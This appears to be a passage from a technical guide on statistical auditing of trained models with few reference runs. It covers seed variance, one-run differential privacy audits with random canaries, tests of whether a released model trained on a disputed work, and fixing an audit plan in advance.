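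An auditor with few runs should also look for a measure that varies little between them. Madaan and colleagues recommend scores based on probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. On ARC-C, the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation across seeds was 46 for accuracy and 382 for the probability-based score. But this ratio can be high even when models are only guessing, as on MMLU, where it was 348, so the auditor should compare the standard deviation with the difference the audit needs to detect.

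### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

| Substitute | What varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training seeds | Order of the post-training examples, and any new starting weights | All variation from pretraining |
| Branches from a late checkpoint | Data order and noise after the split | Everything settled before the split |
| Smaller models | The whole recipe at a smaller size | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |
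| Dropout on a finished model | Random changes to internal values | Solutions that other runs would reach |
| Public collections of models | Whole pretraining runs | Anything specific to the developer's recipe |

**Post-training seeds** are a sound choice if the deleted data appeared only in post-training, because the audited model and its references can then share one pretrained model, as they would in reality. Comparing runs with different seeds can also reveal variation that ordinary error bars leave out. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

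If the deleted data were in the pretraining text, a proper reference needs a new pretraining run, and varying only the post-training seed gives an interval that is too narrow and in the wrong place. Chang and colleagues report that differences between pretraining runs on one dataset contributed 32 per cent of the variance in jailbreak success, and post-training seeds 19 per cent. If an auditor post-trains one pretrained model many times and calculates a 95 per cent interval from the results, its half-width is 1.96 × √19, or 8.5, in units where the total variance is 100. A model from another pretraining run differs from the centre of that interval because of both pretraining runs and its own post-training seed, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(32 + 32 + 19), or 9.1. If the results follow a bell curve, only about 65 per cent of such models fall inside the interval, and the auditor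 wrongly flags the other 35 per cent. These percentages are rough because the variance shares are uncertain.

**Late branches** are useful only if they split before the model saw the deleted data. Otherwise every reference contains the influence that the auditor is looking for. Even a very late split can produce some variation in safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one run differed only in the last 1 per cent of their tokens, yet refused differently after identical post-training. But these branches can't show how much models would vary if the first 99 per cent of training also differed.

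**Smaller models** let an auditor repeat the whole training recipe. They may exaggerate the variation, since the larger models in the Pythia comparison agreed more closely across seeds. But they can also hide it. A 13-billion-weight model that Madaan and colleagues trained scored no better than chance, about 25 per cent, on the standard version of MMLU until it had seen about 800 billion tokens, and then improved suddenly. Models too small or too briefly trained to reach that point will all score near chance, so their results will look stable. If larger runs improve at different times, their scores could differ widely for a while.

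**Public collections** such as DataDecide are free to use, but they may be more useful for estimating the spread between runs than as references. DataDecide has only three pretraining runs per dataset at its largest model size, but it covers 25 datasets, so an auditor can pool the variation within datasets to estimate a standard deviation with 50 degrees of freedom. The interval for three new references then shrinks from ±5.0s to ±2.3s without extra training, but only if the developer's runs vary as much as the public ones.

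Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a way to get more information from a small group of models when deciding which of a system's predictions a human expert should review. For each case, they check how clearly the models' combined output favours one answer. They also make small random changes to each model's internal representation of the input and measure how much its prediction varies. If both checks indicate stability, the system keeps the prediction. Otherwise, it passes the case to the expert.

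Ideally, they would average over the whole Rashomon set. They prove, under assumptions about stability and smoothness, that a case that scores as highly consistent on this average will very probably also do so with a small group of models. The probability of an exception falls exponentially as they add models and random changes. In their experiments with fine-tuned language models, fairly small groups came close to the full set and let through far fewer errors than a single model did.

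The measure is better suited to decisions about individual cases, such as loan applications, than to estimating a reference distribution. Small changes to an input show how close a model is to changing its answer, but another training run may have learned a different answer altogether. If every model in the group comes from one pretrained model, the group also omits variation from pretraining.

### Randomising the data within one run

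An auditor who wants to know how much a training procedure reveals about individual records can avoid reference models altogether. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, developed a method for differentially private training, which promises to limit the influence of any single record. Earlier audits trained hundreds of models with and without one record. The new method uses many records and one run:

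1. Prepare m test records, known as canaries.
2. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
3. Train one model.
4. Score every canary, for example by how far its loss fell during training.
5. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest scores were not. Make no guess about the rest.

If the training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (and δ = 0), each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the other canaries' coins showed. The number of correct guesses out of r therefore tends to be no higher than the number of heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability. If an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, then with 95 per cent confidence the maximum probability is at least 0.836, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6.

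Because the auditor tosses coins to decide which canaries to include in training, the calculation is valid even if the auditor doesn't know how models vary between runs. A canary that happens to be easy for this model will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, but it is just as likely to be in the excluded half as in the included half.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image network trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries. For theoretical upper bounds on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. To get these results, the auditor needed access to the weights at every step and artificial canaries that acted directly on the gradients. When the auditor could only add ordinary images and examine the final model, the lower bounds were much weaker, especially if the training data also contained many non-canary images.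 *UniAud* (2025) warns that such audits may understate the actual risk.

One-run audits are weaker partly because they have no reference models. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) explains that the strongest membership tests, including LiRA, need extra models, so one-run audits usually rely on the plain loss instead. This makes the guesses less accurate, but the lower bound remains valid. For unlearning, Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted the one-run idea but combined several runs to obtain strong bounds.

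Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify three limits that even a perfect guesser can't overcome. They illustrate each with a simple algorithm that offers no privacy at all:

- One algorithm publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so most guesses are no better than chance.
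- Another publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best possible share of correct guesses is, on average, 1/2 + p/2.
- The last publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew all the coins but one could work out the remaining one, but the auditor knows none of them.

The second limit matters most when training varies between runs. If p is 1 per cent, a one-run audit will find nothing 99 times out of 100. More canaries don't help, because they all share the same run. An audit of ten runs would still miss the problem 90 per cent of the time. A one-run audit can prove that a procedure leaks data, but a reassuring result is only weak evidence against rare bad runs.

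### Proving that a released model used some data

Authors and publishers usually want to test a model that somebody else has already trained. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership tests can't prove such a model was trained on a disputed work. The false positive rate (FPR) that matters is the one across models trained without that work, as their example of a record with a loss of 0 or 1 showed. Estimating it would require many such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the runs anyway.

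Researchers have tried to estimate the error rate from other texts instead, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each approach:

- **Texts published after the model's training cutoff.** The model can't have seen them, but they differ from older texts in topic and vocabulary, so it may treat them differently for that reason.
- **Texts from just before and just after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but the comparison covers only works from a short period. The developer may also have collected that source earlier, in which case none of the tested texts was in the training data.
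- **Unpublished drafts of the same work.** Publication changes the rest of the internet. If J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list, a model that never saw the books would still find that name more familiar than the alternatives, because so many other pages mention it.

A sound test is possible if the owner adds something random before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. After the model's release, it would rank all possible numbers by the model's loss and see where the real one comes. If X is the set of possible numbers and the test accuses the developer when the real one is among the k lowest losses, then

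FPR ≤ k/|X|

The proof is that at most k numbers can occupy the k lowest places in any given model. If the newspaper drew its number at random and the model never trained on it, the chance that it drew one of those k numbers is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every model that training might have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them. With a billion possible numbers, a test that flags a number among the lowest thousand has a false-positive rate of at most one in a million.

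This is the rank test above with unused numbers in place of reference models. Nineteen extra training runs and nineteen extra numbers both give a p-value of 5 per cent, but the numbers cost almost nothing. The newspaper's number must be truly random, and nobody else may copy it. A court would presumably also want evidence that the newspaper didn't choose it after seeing the model.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. First, an owner can watermark text before publishing it by slightly favouring words from a secret random list. A model trained on the text picks up the same preference, which is detectable even if only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. Second, an owner can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If the passage is one of a vast number of plausible continuations and the owner tried only a few short prompts, a chance match is practically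 impossible, though the exact odds are unknown because nobody can count the continuations. Such a match also doesn't show whether the developer copied the passage from the owner's website or from someone who quoted it.

This is consistent with Steinke and colleagues, whose auditor controls which records enter the training data. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests under that condition. Their objection concerns works that were already public when the dispute began, as is the case for most people who suspect that a developer used their work.

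### What to fix before the runs begin

When there are few references, every choice that an auditor makes after seeing the results can change the verdict. A plan for the invented example, written before anyone trains a reference, might look like this:

| To fix | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Recipe | All original data except the record, with the same code and settings and a stated rule for the gap in the batch |
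| Sources of variation | New starting weights and data order from the beginning of pretraining, with seeds drawn by the auditor |
| Number of runs | 19, with none added later |
| Measure | Average loss per token on the record |
| Threshold | Flag the model if its loss is below all 19 |

The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. *Through the Looking Glass* separates successful runs from failed ones by general quality alone, using a rule fixed before the property of interest was calculated. An auditor should do the same, and should select runs the way the developer did, or the references and the audited model are no longer exchangeable.

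Fixing the number of runs stops a developer from adding references until one has a lower loss than the audited model. Without that limit, the developer would nearly always succeed eventually, even if the model retains a trace, as long as retraining sometimes produces losses that low.

Trying several measures and reporting the most striking one makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent measures, each tested at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own experiments, where they tried different numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound. They suggest using one set of observations to choose the number of guesses and another for the audit. Chang and colleagues wrote down their predictions and how they would interpret the results before running each experiment, and they list their other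 findings separately as exploratory.

If the budget covers only three runs, the threshold in the table has to change, because the audited model could easily have the lowest of four losses by chance. The auditor could use a standard deviation from public models and state in the plan why it should apply. If there is no good reason to think it does, the auditor would do better to publish the three reference losses next to the audited model's and not issue a pass or fail.
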